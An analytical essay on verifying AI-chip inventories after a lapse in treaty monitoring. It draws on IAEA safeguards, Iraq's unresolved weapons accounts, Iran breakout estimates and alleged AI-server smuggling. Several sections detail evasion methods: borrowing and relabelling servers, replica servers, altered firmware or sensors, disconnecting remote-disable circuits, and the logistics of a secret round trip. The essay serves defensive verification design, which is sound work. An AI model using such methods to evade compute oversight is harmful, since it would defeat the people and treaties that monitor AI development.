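Pakistan did much better with copied designs, although American experts had considered it too backward to build a bomb. Collins and Frantz report that Khan also brought home a list of Urenco's suppliers, and he bought from those European companies what Pakistan could not make. A government that copied an accelerator could try the same. It would find fewer sellers, because only one company sells the most advanced lithography machines, while many could make a vacuum valve for a centrifuge plant. That is a reason to give a copied chip layout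 less weight than copied centrifuge drawings, as long as export controls on those machines and the memory hold.

The argument is weaker for a country with its own chip industry. China already designs and manufactures AI accelerators. Its engineers could study how Nvidia moves data around a chip or distributes power, and adapt the ideas to factories they already have. They might save time, as Pakistan did, without ever making an H100. The saving is hard to estimate, because engineers can learn a good deal from published documentation and testing a working chip.

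Even then, the owner of the example store could have studied its chips long before the gap. A lapse would matter more for layout if the hall held a chip model that the host government had never been free to examine, such as a new foreign accelerator that arrived under seal. Inspectors there should treat a single missing or dead chip as a possible loss of the design, however small its share of the store's computing capacity.

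## Whether chips left and came back: borrowing, smuggling and stand-in servers

A government could also take servers out of the example store, use them elsewhere and put them back before the inspectors returned. Nuclear inspectors have long planned for a related trick, in which an operator moves material between sites so that each site looks complete when it is inspected. Their remedy would catch chips missing on the day of the recount, but not chips already back in their racks.

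### Borrowing between sites

The IAEA glossary lists "borrowing nuclear material from other facilities" among the ways to hide a diversion. An older handbook, IAEA (1985), adds that the borrowed material could come from stocks the government never reported. Suppose a country has two stores, each with 100 fuel assemblies on its books, and the operator has secretly removed ten from the first. The operator moves ten assemblies from the second store to the first before inspectors visit it on Monday, then returns them before the inspectors visit the second store on Thursday. The inspectors count 100 assemblies at each store, although the two stores hold only 190 in total.

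Inspectors can defeat this by inspecting both stores at the same time, or by sealing the first store after counting it so that the ten borrowed assemblies cannot leave. According to the 1985 handbook, one purpose of seals and cameras is to help ensure that inspectors count each item "without duplication".

Borrowing is harder when inspectors also check each item's identity, as they can with fuel assemblies and chips, because the owner would then have to relabel the borrowed items. The table shows what inspectors would find if they read only labels and did not seal the first store before visiting the second.

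| What the owner did with 125 servers | Stores inspected a week apart | Stores inspected together |
|---|---|---|
| Sold them and borrowed relabelled ones from the other store | Nothing missing | 125 missing |
| Kept them at a hidden site throughout | 125 missing | 125 missing |
| Used them at a hidden site and returned them before the first inspection | Nothing missing | Nothing missing |

While monitoring is in place, inspectors can discourage the round trip in the last row by visiting without notice, since an owner who expects a visit any day cannot safely send servers away for weeks. During a gap there are no visits, and the government will usually know when the gap will end because it has to let the inspectors in. It can delay agreeing to a date until the servers are back.

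### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how easily someone could move servers unnoticed. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is 66 times the example store and roughly a third of China's total computing capacity.

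The researchers combined two estimates. One starts with indictments and news investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. The researchers reduced these figures to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up to allow for undetected smuggling. Based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, they assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected, though the share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. The median result was about 530,000.

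The other estimate starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal, so reporters can find sellers willing to talk. The researchers multiplied the estimated number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI lists cases, most of them allegations, that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 43 per cent of the combined median. Two of the cases account for nine-tenths of that total. Most of the median therefore depends on assumptions about undocumented smuggling.

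### Replica servers for the auditors

The largest case, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker, of using a company in Southeast Asia as a front for Chinese buyers. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

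The group then allegedly filled the front company's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. Super Micro's own compliance team inspected one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach serial-number stickers. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them. According to Fortune (2026), the group is also accused of organising an on-site team to set up the replicas, with meals and vans provided.

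Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by then, as Constantin reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. No trial has tested the prosecutors' account of the replicas.

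The other large case, Megaspeed, rests on weaker evidence. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that this Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites found about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as a possible diversion. Thairath Online reports that Nvidia says its inspections accounted for every chip and that it found no evidence of diversion. Bloomberg also found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, according to Thairath Online.

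The two cases may overlap. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the front company as separate. If some of the same servers are involved in both cases, Epoch AI's list counts them twice.

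Smaller cases involve similar methods. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes charges against Greg Lui, a Californian dealer accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false papers naming permitted buyers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges a route through Thailand. The Hao Global case is one of the few to get beyond allegation. According to Epoch AI, a plea deal in that case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

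### From one-way smuggling to a round trip

Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers went to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's figures for the case imply an average of about $31,000 per chip, so this would be roughly 16,000 chips in 2,000 eight-chip servers. If the allegation is true, a private group secretly moved more servers in about three weeks than the 1,250 in the example store.

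These cases show that people can move accelerators in bulk without anyone stopping them in time, but none of the servers came back. The buyers had paid for them and wanted to keep them. When auditors asked to see the servers, the group allegedly built thousands of replicas instead of borrowing the real ones for a few days.

Unlike smugglers, a government emptying its own store would not need a front company, and it would not have to cross a border if the second site were in the same country. But it would have to unplug working equipment and return every piece by a deadline, whereas smugglers ship new servers in boxes.

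The smuggling cases also suggest that evidence can take a long time to surface. Prosecutors announced the first charges about ten months after the $510 million in shipments. An inspector who recounts the example store the day after a 60-day gap may wait just as long for the first sign that any chips had left the store.

Audits in the chip trade, like recounts, reveal little about where equipment has been. In late 2024, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to a report by The Information cited in Fortune (2025). A customer could pass that check with servers that had spent the previous month somewhere else. Inspectors who watched IR-6 centrifuges arrive at Fordow likewise learned little about where the machines had been.

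### How much of the 60 days is left

A round trip uses up part of the gap:

usable days = 60 − removal − transport out − installation − removal at the second site − transport back − reinstallation

There seem to be no published figures for how long it takes to empty a data hall in secret, so the times here are assumptions. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kg. Suppose a team of three takes an hour and a half to disconnect, remove and pack one, and three hours to install and test one. In a 12-hour day, each team can remove eight servers or install four. The second site is in the same country, two days away by lorry, and already has power, cooling and network cables. Each step finishes before the next begins, and the table rounds its length up to whole days.

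| Step | 125 servers, 10 teams | 1,250 servers, 40 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from the store | 2 days | 4 days |
| Drive to the second site | 2 | 2 |
| Install and test | 4 | 8 |
| Remove from the second site | 2 | 4 |
| Drive back | 2 | 2 |
| Reinstall in the store | 4 | 8 |
| **Left for use** | **44** | **32** |

The 125 servers provide 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 12 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. In 44 days they could perform nearly four times that much computation. The full store could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in its 32 days, roughly half of what it could do if it ran in its own hall for the whole gap.

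The government might accept that loss to avoid leaving evidence at the hall. A site for 125 servers would draw only about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner, so the second site might already contain undeclared chips when the registered ones arrive.

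The result depends heavily on the number of workers. With only ten teams, moving all 1,250 servers out and back would take 100 days, which is longer than the gap. Distance matters less if the government moves only 125 servers. Even if each journey took ten days instead of two, it would still have 28 days to use them.

Under the table's assumptions, a forbidden training run that relied on either trip would need a gap of at least about four weeks. More workers or overlapping steps would shorten that, but a round trip would still take far longer than a run in the hall, which could pass the limit in little more than a day. After a gap of a week, inspectors should worry much more about use in the hall than about a secret trip.

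### Traces of a round trip

If a lorry carries 25 servers, the small trip needs five loads each way and the large one 50. Commercial hauliers would keep waybills and invoices, and gate logs or toll cameras might record the vehicles. A government using army lorries could avoid most of this paperwork. Fifty loads leaving a hall that is supposed to be switched off would stand out if a satellite happened to photograph them, but five might pass for routine deliveries.

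Technicians who remove servers and return them scratch rack rails, wear the plating on connectors and disturb dust. They may also put servers back in the wrong positions or route a cable differently. A few marks could come from old repairs, but fresh marks on 125 servers in neighbouring racks would be hard to explain that way. Inspectors can tell which marks are new only if they photographed the racks before the gap.

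Inspectors could also coat the screws that hold each server in place with varnish containing reflective particles. The particles settle in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce, and arms-control researchers have developed tags on this principle. If the pattern still matched its earlier photograph, the screw had probably not moved. Unlike a camera, the tag needs no power or supervision during the gap. It would show that someone had removed a server, but not where the server had gone.

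A server's software may retain traces of the second site, such as a network address, newer firmware or a log of unfamiliar air temperatures. A careful operator would restore the old settings, but might make mistakes in restoring 125 machines. Any wear from use at the second site would be as hard to interpret as wear from use in the hall.

Witnesses may be the hardest trace to remove. The small trip would involve 30 technicians as well as drivers and guards, and the large one at least 120 technicians. The alleged Super Micro scheme relied on people who were filmed and whose encrypted messages are now part of the prosecutors' case. But American investigators or their partners could reach those people, whereas the staff of a government storage site might never speak to a foreign inspector alone.

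### A genuine chip in an altered server

Reading the sticker is the weakest way to check a chip's identity, as the alleged replicas suggest, because a sticker can go on anything. Reading serial numbers through the server's software would expose a replica that does not switch on, but altered firmware could report false numbers. In a stronger test, the chip signs a random number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer recorded when it made the chip. A replica would fail unless somebody had copied the secret key.

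A chip that has left and come back passes all of these tests because it is the registered chip. The key is in one piece of silicon, and the signature authenticates only that piece. The server around it contains voltage regulators, network cards, storage drives and a small management controller with its own firmware, and the owner could have changed any of them.

A violator could modify a server in several useful ways. New controller firmware could leave certain start-ups out of the log, and a small component added to the circuit board could reload that firmware whenever inspectors replaced it. A substituted network card could send data out by an unexpected route, and an altered sensor could report less power than the server was using. If a future treaty relied on circuits that let inspectors disable chips remotely, the owner could disconnect those circuits. These are inferences from how servers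 are built, because no treaty chips exist yet.

An owner could make some of these changes in the hall, but delicate work on circuit boards is easier in a laboratory. Under the earlier assumptions, moving 125 servers to a laboratory and back would take ten days, because they would not need to be installed there. That would leave 50 days for the work.

The 1985 IAEA handbook suggests a new inventory when seals or cameras fail. This is usually enough for fuel assemblies, because inspectors need to know only that the material is there. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, but would visit less often as tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips took over part of the monitoring. Inspectors would then depend on measurements from the chips themselves, and an inventory cannot show that those measurements are still trustworthy.

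Before trusting a returned server, inspectors would have to compare its circuit boards with photographs and X-rays of unaltered boards. The parts on a board are large enough for ordinary industrial X-ray machines, so this is far easier than imaging a chip's layout. Inspectors could also install fresh firmware from a copy kept outside the country, and run a known calculation while measuring the server's power use with their own meter. Replacing cheap parts such as network cards might be quicker than examining them.

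Examining a random sample would save work if the owner had altered many servers. If a fraction p of the servers have been altered and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of missing every altered one is roughly

(1 − p)^n

If the owner had altered 125 of the 1,250 servers (p = 0.1), inspectors who examined 29 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered server. For the same chance, they would have to examine about 560 if the owner had altered only five, and 1,188 if the owner had altered only one. These figures assume that the examination always recognises an altered server, which is optimistic for a well-made implant.

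Checking a sample is therefore reasonable protection against changes that help the owner only at large scale, such as disabling the limits on a whole training cluster, but poor protection against one altered network card that leaks data. A full examination can wait while servers stay switched off under fresh seals, but inspectors should finish it before any server goes back to supervised work.

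## Iraq, 1998 to 2004: when missing records became estimated weapons

After inspectors have examined every server and questioned every technician, some records may still be missing, and someone has to decide what the gaps mean. In 2002, American intelligence agencies took gaps in Iraq's accounting for its weapons as a sign that it was hiding some, and searches after the 2003 invasion showed that they were wrong. They had made the opposite mistake in 1990, when they detected no organised nuclear weapons programme and concluded that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until late in the decade.

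### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and any missiles with a range above 150 km, under international supervision. Iraq declared part of its arsenal and hid the rest. By its own account, it then destroyed much of the hidden part and most of the records that summer, with no inspectors present. UN Special Commission inspectors spent the next seven years using fragments and surviving papers to try to work out what had existed.

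UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. For much of 2002 it set conditions for their return, such as an end to sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). A successor body, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections on 27 November 2002 and had less than four months before the invasion.

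The accounts of what had become of the weapons Iraq made before 1991 already did not balance when the inspectors left, and the lapse stopped the work of reconciling them. The lapse also raised the question of what Iraq had done since 1998. Iraq said it had done nothing forbidden, so inspectors had no declared quantity to check.

UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, a list dated 6 March 2003, warns that four years without inspections was long enough for significant weapons work, because Iraq had once built a biological weapons plant and produced over 27,000 litres of agent within two years. By March, however, inspectors had found no banned chemical or biological work from those four years. They had established that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded its permitted range, because it had flown 183 km in tests. This violation was comparatively easy to confirm because the missiles still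 existed and experts could examine them.

### The balance for mustard gas

Mustard, a chemical agent that blisters the skin and lungs, made up about 70 per cent of Iraq's chemical arsenal, according to UNMOVIC's figures.

| | Tonnes | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 2,850 | Iraq's declaration |
| Used, 1983 to 1988 | −2,070 | Iraq's declaration |
| Discarded during production | −100 | Iraq's declaration |
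| Destroyed after the Gulf War | −596 | Inspectors supervised it |
| **Left over** | **84** | Subtraction |

UNMOVIC estimated that up to about 80 tonnes of mustard agent was unaccounted for, in as many as 550 artillery shells and 450 aircraft bombs. Iraq said the bombs had burned in an accidental fire, and in March 2003 it said its shell figures had been approximations. UNMOVIC could not confirm either explanation. It took the unaccounted-for quantity seriously because mustard keeps well, and shells it tested after at least 12 years in storage still held high-purity agent.

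The missing 84 tonnes of mustard agent were 3 per cent of what Iraq said it had produced. Iraq had used most of its mustard in the war with Iran, and no independent observer recorded how much. An error of 4 per cent in Iraq's declared use could therefore eliminate the gap or double it. South Africa's uranium accounts also had a gap, but inspectors there could sample stored leftovers and compare them with years of plant records. Inspectors in Iraq could not sample mustard that Iraq had used in the war.

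An Iraqi air force paper that inspectors found in July 1998 suggested that the remainder might be far larger. It indicated that Iraq had dropped 6,526 fewer chemical bombs during the war than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard. Iraq replied that the paper left out three air bases that had lost their records in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation when it wrote its list.

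### Anthrax that Iraq could have made

Iraq said it had produced 8,445 litres of anthrax, filled some bombs and missile warheads with it, and destroyed the remaining 3,400 litres or so at its Al Hakam plant in the summer of 1991. Inspectors found live anthrax at the disposal site, which showed that Iraq had dumped some there. As with the plutonium samples from North Korea, they could identify the material but not the quantity, so they had no reliable figure to subtract from the amount produced.

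Inspectors therefore estimated how much anthrax Iraq could have made. The UN Special Commission calculated 22,000 to 39,000 litres from the available equipment, or 15,000 to 25,000 litres from the growth media (nutrients for the bacteria) that were unaccounted for. UNMOVIC settled on a smaller excess of 7,000 litres, based on unpublished information that Iraq held that much more biological agent at the time of the Gulf War than it had declared. It calculated that two plants could have brewed that much anthrax in the first half of January 1991, using about 140 kg of yeast extract. Iraq had reported 167 kg lost or stolen. UNMOVIC saw a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed 10,000 litres, which is roughly the sum of these 7,000 litres and the 3,400.

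Some of the evidence pointed to undeclared work, especially traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making it. The calculations about equipment and yeast extract are weaker evidence, because they show only that Iraq had the means. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of growth media, and UNMOVIC could account for the total only to within a few per cent. The 140 kg are about 0.3 per cent of that total, so bad bookkeeping could explain them.

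Iraq tried to supply better evidence in the last weeks before the war. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003) reports that Iraq promised a method for verifying how much anthrax and VX, a nerve agent, it had destroyed. Iraq also dug up a firing range where it said it had blown up its biological bombs, and by 3 March had recovered eight complete bombs and 94 base plates. UNMOVIC doubted that this would establish how many biological bombs Iraq had destroyed, because the chemical version had an identical base plate.

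### From a remainder to a stockpile

The American agencies published their joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, in October 2002, five months before UNMOVIC's list, but they knew the older balances from the Special Commission. They admitted having "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, yet judged that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly 500, much of it added in the past year.

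A presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman later traced the source of these numbers. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, analysts had estimated in 1999, from irregularities in Iraq's accounts, that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tonnes. They thought it could make another 200 tonnes from chemical ingredients that were also unaccounted for. In the 2002 estimate, the old maximum of 100 tonnes became the minimum. The new maximum of 500 tonnes reflected practical considerations, such as the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War and its limited means of delivering the weapons.

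The claim that Iraq had added to its stock came mainly from satellite images. These showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used around chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were supporting chemical shipments, that the number of shipments meant Iraq's forces already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production. Suppose each inference had an 80 per cent chance of being right if the previous one was. The chain as a whole would then hold with a probability of

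0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent

An analyst could honestly write "probably" at every step and still reach a conclusion with little better than even odds of being right. The commission calls this layering, and criticises the estimate for not carrying the doubt at each step forward to the next. In this case the first inference was wrong. After the war, imagery analysts concluded that the activity at one of the most suspicious sites had been conventional maintenance and logistics. Even the apparent increase in shipments may have resulted from American satellites photographing more of the sites from March 2002.

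Confidence about biological weapons also raised confidence about chemical ones. A chemical weapons analyst told the commission that colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme. They moved back from that view after reports of mobile biological laboratories, reasoning that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Nearly all those reports came from a source codenamed Curveball, who had made them up.

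### What the search found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of investigators, searched sites, read documents and questioned scientists. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile on its own in 1991. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production, and the few chemical munitions that turned up were old and abandoned. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had intended to restart the chemical programme once sanctions ended.

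Even with Iraq under occupation, the investigators could not establish what had happened to hundreds of munitions made before 1991. Their head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that some questions about retained stocks had no definite answer, but that he judged there were no such stocks, RFE/RL reported.

The Senate inquiry concentrated on the reasoning behind the prewar assessments. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), its staff tried to ignore what searchers had found after the war until they had finished assessing the earlier intelligence. Working in that order helps to distinguish a bad argument from a reasonable one that turned out wrong.

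The committee accepted at least one inference from missing records. The October estimate, citing gaps in the accounts, suggested that Iraq had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. Inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds Iraq imported, but they doubted Iraq's story about some of them and could not trace about 50 warheads. Excerpts published by OnTheIssues (2004) show that the committee considered the missile judgement reasonable and clearly explained. The excerpts also show that it was more critical of the estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, which it called an analytical judgement with no intelligence reporting of a stockpile that size behind it.

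### Three claims about the same gap

People arguing about Iraq often ran three claims together.

| Claim | What it needed | How it stood after the search |
|---|---|---|
| The records do not balance | Subtraction | Still true of hundreds of munitions |
| Forbidden weapons may exist | No evidence that ruled them out | True only of a few old munitions |
| A large stockpile probably exists | Evidence likelier with a stockpile than without one | Wrong |

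Missing papers did little to support the third claim, because a government that had secretly destroyed its weapons and then its paperwork would leave much the same gap in the records as one that had hidden the weapons. Iraq's evasiveness was ambiguous too. The commission describes Saddam Hussein as trying to escape sanctions, which gave him a reason to disarm, but also as wanting to project strength at home and abroad by keeping others guessing.

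Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea and now led UNMOVIC, mostly kept to the first two claims. In January 2003 he told the Security Council that UNMOVIC was "not presuming" that Iraq had forbidden items, according to The Independent. In March he asked for credible accounts of the missing items, "or the proscribed items if they exist", according to a CNN transcript (2003). UNMOVIC's own wording on anthrax went further, so intelligence agencies were not the only ones to move from one claim to the next.

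The commission's main criticism was that analysts came to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. Security Council resolutions obliged Iraq to show that it had disarmed, and a government could reasonably make policy on that basis. But analysts had to estimate what Iraq actually possessed, and Iraq's obligation had no bearing on that. Some even read contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception, so almost nothing could have changed their minds.

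### Why the suspicion was reasonable

The analysts had good reasons to distrust an inspection that found nothing in Iraq. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. In the estimate of November 1990, the agencies had taken their failure to detect an organised programme as a sign that Iraq had not got far, which would have been sound reasoning only if they had been likely to detect one.

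Iraq then hid its biological programme from inspectors working in the country. It converted Al Hakam, its main production plant, to civilian use, and until 1995 presented it as a civilian plant that visitors could see. Iraq said the plant was making a bacterial pesticide, but inspectors eventually analysed the product and found that the strain lacked the genes it needed to kill insects. In July 1995, after inspectors had gathered overwhelming evidence, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale.

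Given this history, an analyst in 2002 would have been careless not to consider whether Iraq had hidden weapons. The commission accepts that the suspicion was a fair starting point, but faults the agencies for turning it into a presumption. Silberman also said in PBS's *Inaccurate Intelligence* that the agencies had relied on assumptions without good evidence. The agencies had learned from 1991 that finding nothing proves little, but they then treated it as a reason for more suspicion.

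### What this means for a chip store

An inspector could do a similar calculation for the example store. The owner has declared no computing for the 60 days, so the inspector could accurately report the hall's maximum for that period, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as unaccounted for. But that number depends only on the size of the hall and the length of the gap, so it would be the same if the chips had never been switched on. Reading it as an estimate of secret training would mistake capacity for output, as happened with the anthrax.

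An unexplained gap is therefore not evidence of a violation in itself, but the pattern of missing records can be. If the local power company never keeps daily readings, inspectors can infer nothing about the owner from their absence. They have reason for suspicion if the company has five years of daily readings and lacks only those 60 days, because an honest owner's records would seldom be missing for exactly that period. Inspectors should ask how often records of that kind go missing at sites where nothing is wrong.

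If the Iraq Survey Group was right, Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile 12 years before the invasion but could not prove it because it had no witnesses. An honest owner who scrapped 50 broken servers during the monitoring gap, or wiped old drives for security, could have the same trouble proving it. The draft treaty's rule on certified destruction covers the servers, and a similar rule could forbid owners to delete logs or wipe drives while monitoring is down.

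A clean recount is evidence against theft, but neither it nor the gap in monitoring shows whether the chips ran. Treating the recount as evidence that they stayed off would repeat the mistake of 1990. The inspectors who visited Al Hakam before 1995 had more to go on than a recount provides, since they could look at equipment and take samples, but Iraq still hid the plant's purpose from them for about four years.

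A treaty could still put the burden of proof on the owner, as the Security Council did with Iraq. It might require chips to stay switched off until the owner explained a gap, without anyone claiming the owner had cheated. The owner would need to know beforehand what explanation would be enough. UNMOVIC tried to provide this by ending each entry on its list with actions Iraq could take, partly so that Iraq would not face new demands after meeting the first ones. It admitted that describing a problem precisely was usually easier than defining every way Iraq might resolve it.

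## Putting the uncertainty into a breakout estimate

Once inspectors have recounted the example store and tested what they can, governments will want to know how much warning they would have if the owner broke the agreement. That depends partly on what the owner did while monitoring had lapsed, which perhaps only the owner knows. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal also had to work with incomplete information, and they settled on a target breakout time of one year.

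### How officials arrived at a year for Iran

For a uranium programme, breakout time usually means the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Engineers measure the effort of separating isotopes in separative work units (SWU). The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet by a former senior IAEA official, puts the effort for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU if the country starts with natural uranium. Iran's oldest centrifuge model, the IR-1, managed between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The calculation is then

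breakout time = work needed / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

While the deal was under negotiation, Iran had about 9,000 of these machines running. At 1 SWU each a year, they would have needed 5,000 / 9,000 = 0.56 years, or six to seven months. The final deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 machines, which would have needed 5,000 / 5,060 = 0.99 years.

Starting with partly enriched uranium shortens the breakout time, because most of the enrichment work comes early. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). If the 9,000 machines had started with uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent, they would have needed about three months. The deal therefore also capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride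 enriched to 3.67 per cent. That amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as one weapon's worth.

The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that breakout would take more than a year under the two limits combined. Dividing the enrichment work required by the centrifuges' annual capacity gives slightly less than a year, even if Iran doesn't use its stock, so officials presumably assumed slower machines or some lost time. At 0.75 SWU a year each, the 5,060 centrifuges would need almost 16 months. The Washington Institute's fact sheet, written when reports suggested that Iran would keep 6,500 machines, estimated seven to eight months with a 500 kg stock. It also raised the question of what assumptions Washington had used.

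Analysts can settle some of these disagreements by testing the machines. The American government had its own cascade of IR-1 centrifuges for such tests, according to a New York Times report cited by the Arms Control Association. Iran's newer centrifuges had a shorter public record, which made estimates of their output less precise. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put Iran's breakout time in late February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Estimates in June 2020 ranged from three to six months.

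The one-year figure covered only Iran's declared plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). It also left out roughly 14,000 IR-1s that Iran could keep in storage. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to think that Iran would not use these in a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied that installing them would take too long. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 the next year, and hastily installed machines tend to break. Inspectors would notice the work long before Iran finished it.

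That defence does not apply to the example store, because its chips are already in their racks with power and network cables attached. The operator might be able to restart them within days, so a breakout estimate for chips has to include the stored ones from the start.

After Iran stopped monitoring of its centrifuge workshops, analysts also had to allow for uncounted machines. Iran Watch estimates that 1,500 centrifuges would fit in the area of an ice hockey rink. If each of the 1,300 uncounted centrifuges in its example performed 5 SWU a year, the Washington Institute's figure for one advanced model, together they would perform 6,500 SWU a year. That is more than all the centrifuges the deal had allowed Iran to run. A guess about how many centrifuges were made during the gap could therefore affect the estimate more than the machines the deal let inspectors count.

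Iran's breakout time depended on experience as well as machines. By March 2022 an American official put it as low as one week. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to officials, a return to the deal would have lengthened it again, but to less than a year, because Iran had learned from running more sophisticated centrifuges. Iran would have kept that knowledge even if it had given up the machines.

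Governments need this time both to notice a breakout and to stop it. The Washington Institute's fact sheet allows perhaps two weeks for inspectors to notice an open violation, and at least three months to confirm a hidden one from environmental samples, which would leave only three or four months to act. Breakout time measures what a country could do, whether or not it intends to. Iran's fell from about a year to between three and six months as it breached the deal in 2019 and 2020, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran had moved towards a decision to build a bomb.

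### The same arithmetic for chips

For a store of chips, the basic formula is

computation = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run actually achieves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. In one day the example store could then perform

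10,000 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 8.55 × 10^23 FLOP

It would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP after 1.2 days and could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. Scher and colleagues calculated the times in the table for 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The figures for a larger run and for the 60-day gap come from extending their method.

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10^22 FLOP | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Most FLOP in 60 days |
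|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 12 | 5.1 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 | 117 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 1,169 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 | 11,691 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 | 73,070 | 8.2 × 10^22 |

Choosing the target is harder. A uranium estimate can use the IAEA's figure of 25 kg, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They cautiously set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what some near-frontier models of 2025 used. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A government that passed the limit would have broken the agreement but would probably still be far from superintelligence.

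A breakout estimate therefore needs a second, larger figure, such as 10^26 FLOP. Training runs of that size are no longer unusual, since Epoch AI has projected that about 10 to 80 notable models will exceed it by 2027. The full example store would need 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### How much a secret run could save

Let W be the computation that the target requires, R the amount the store can perform in a day, and B the amount that the government secretly completed during the gap and saved. When the inspectors return, the time it still needs is

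(W − B) / R

The same chips cannot have done more than R each day. In a gap of g days, B is therefore at most R × g, and the time still needed is at least

W / R − g

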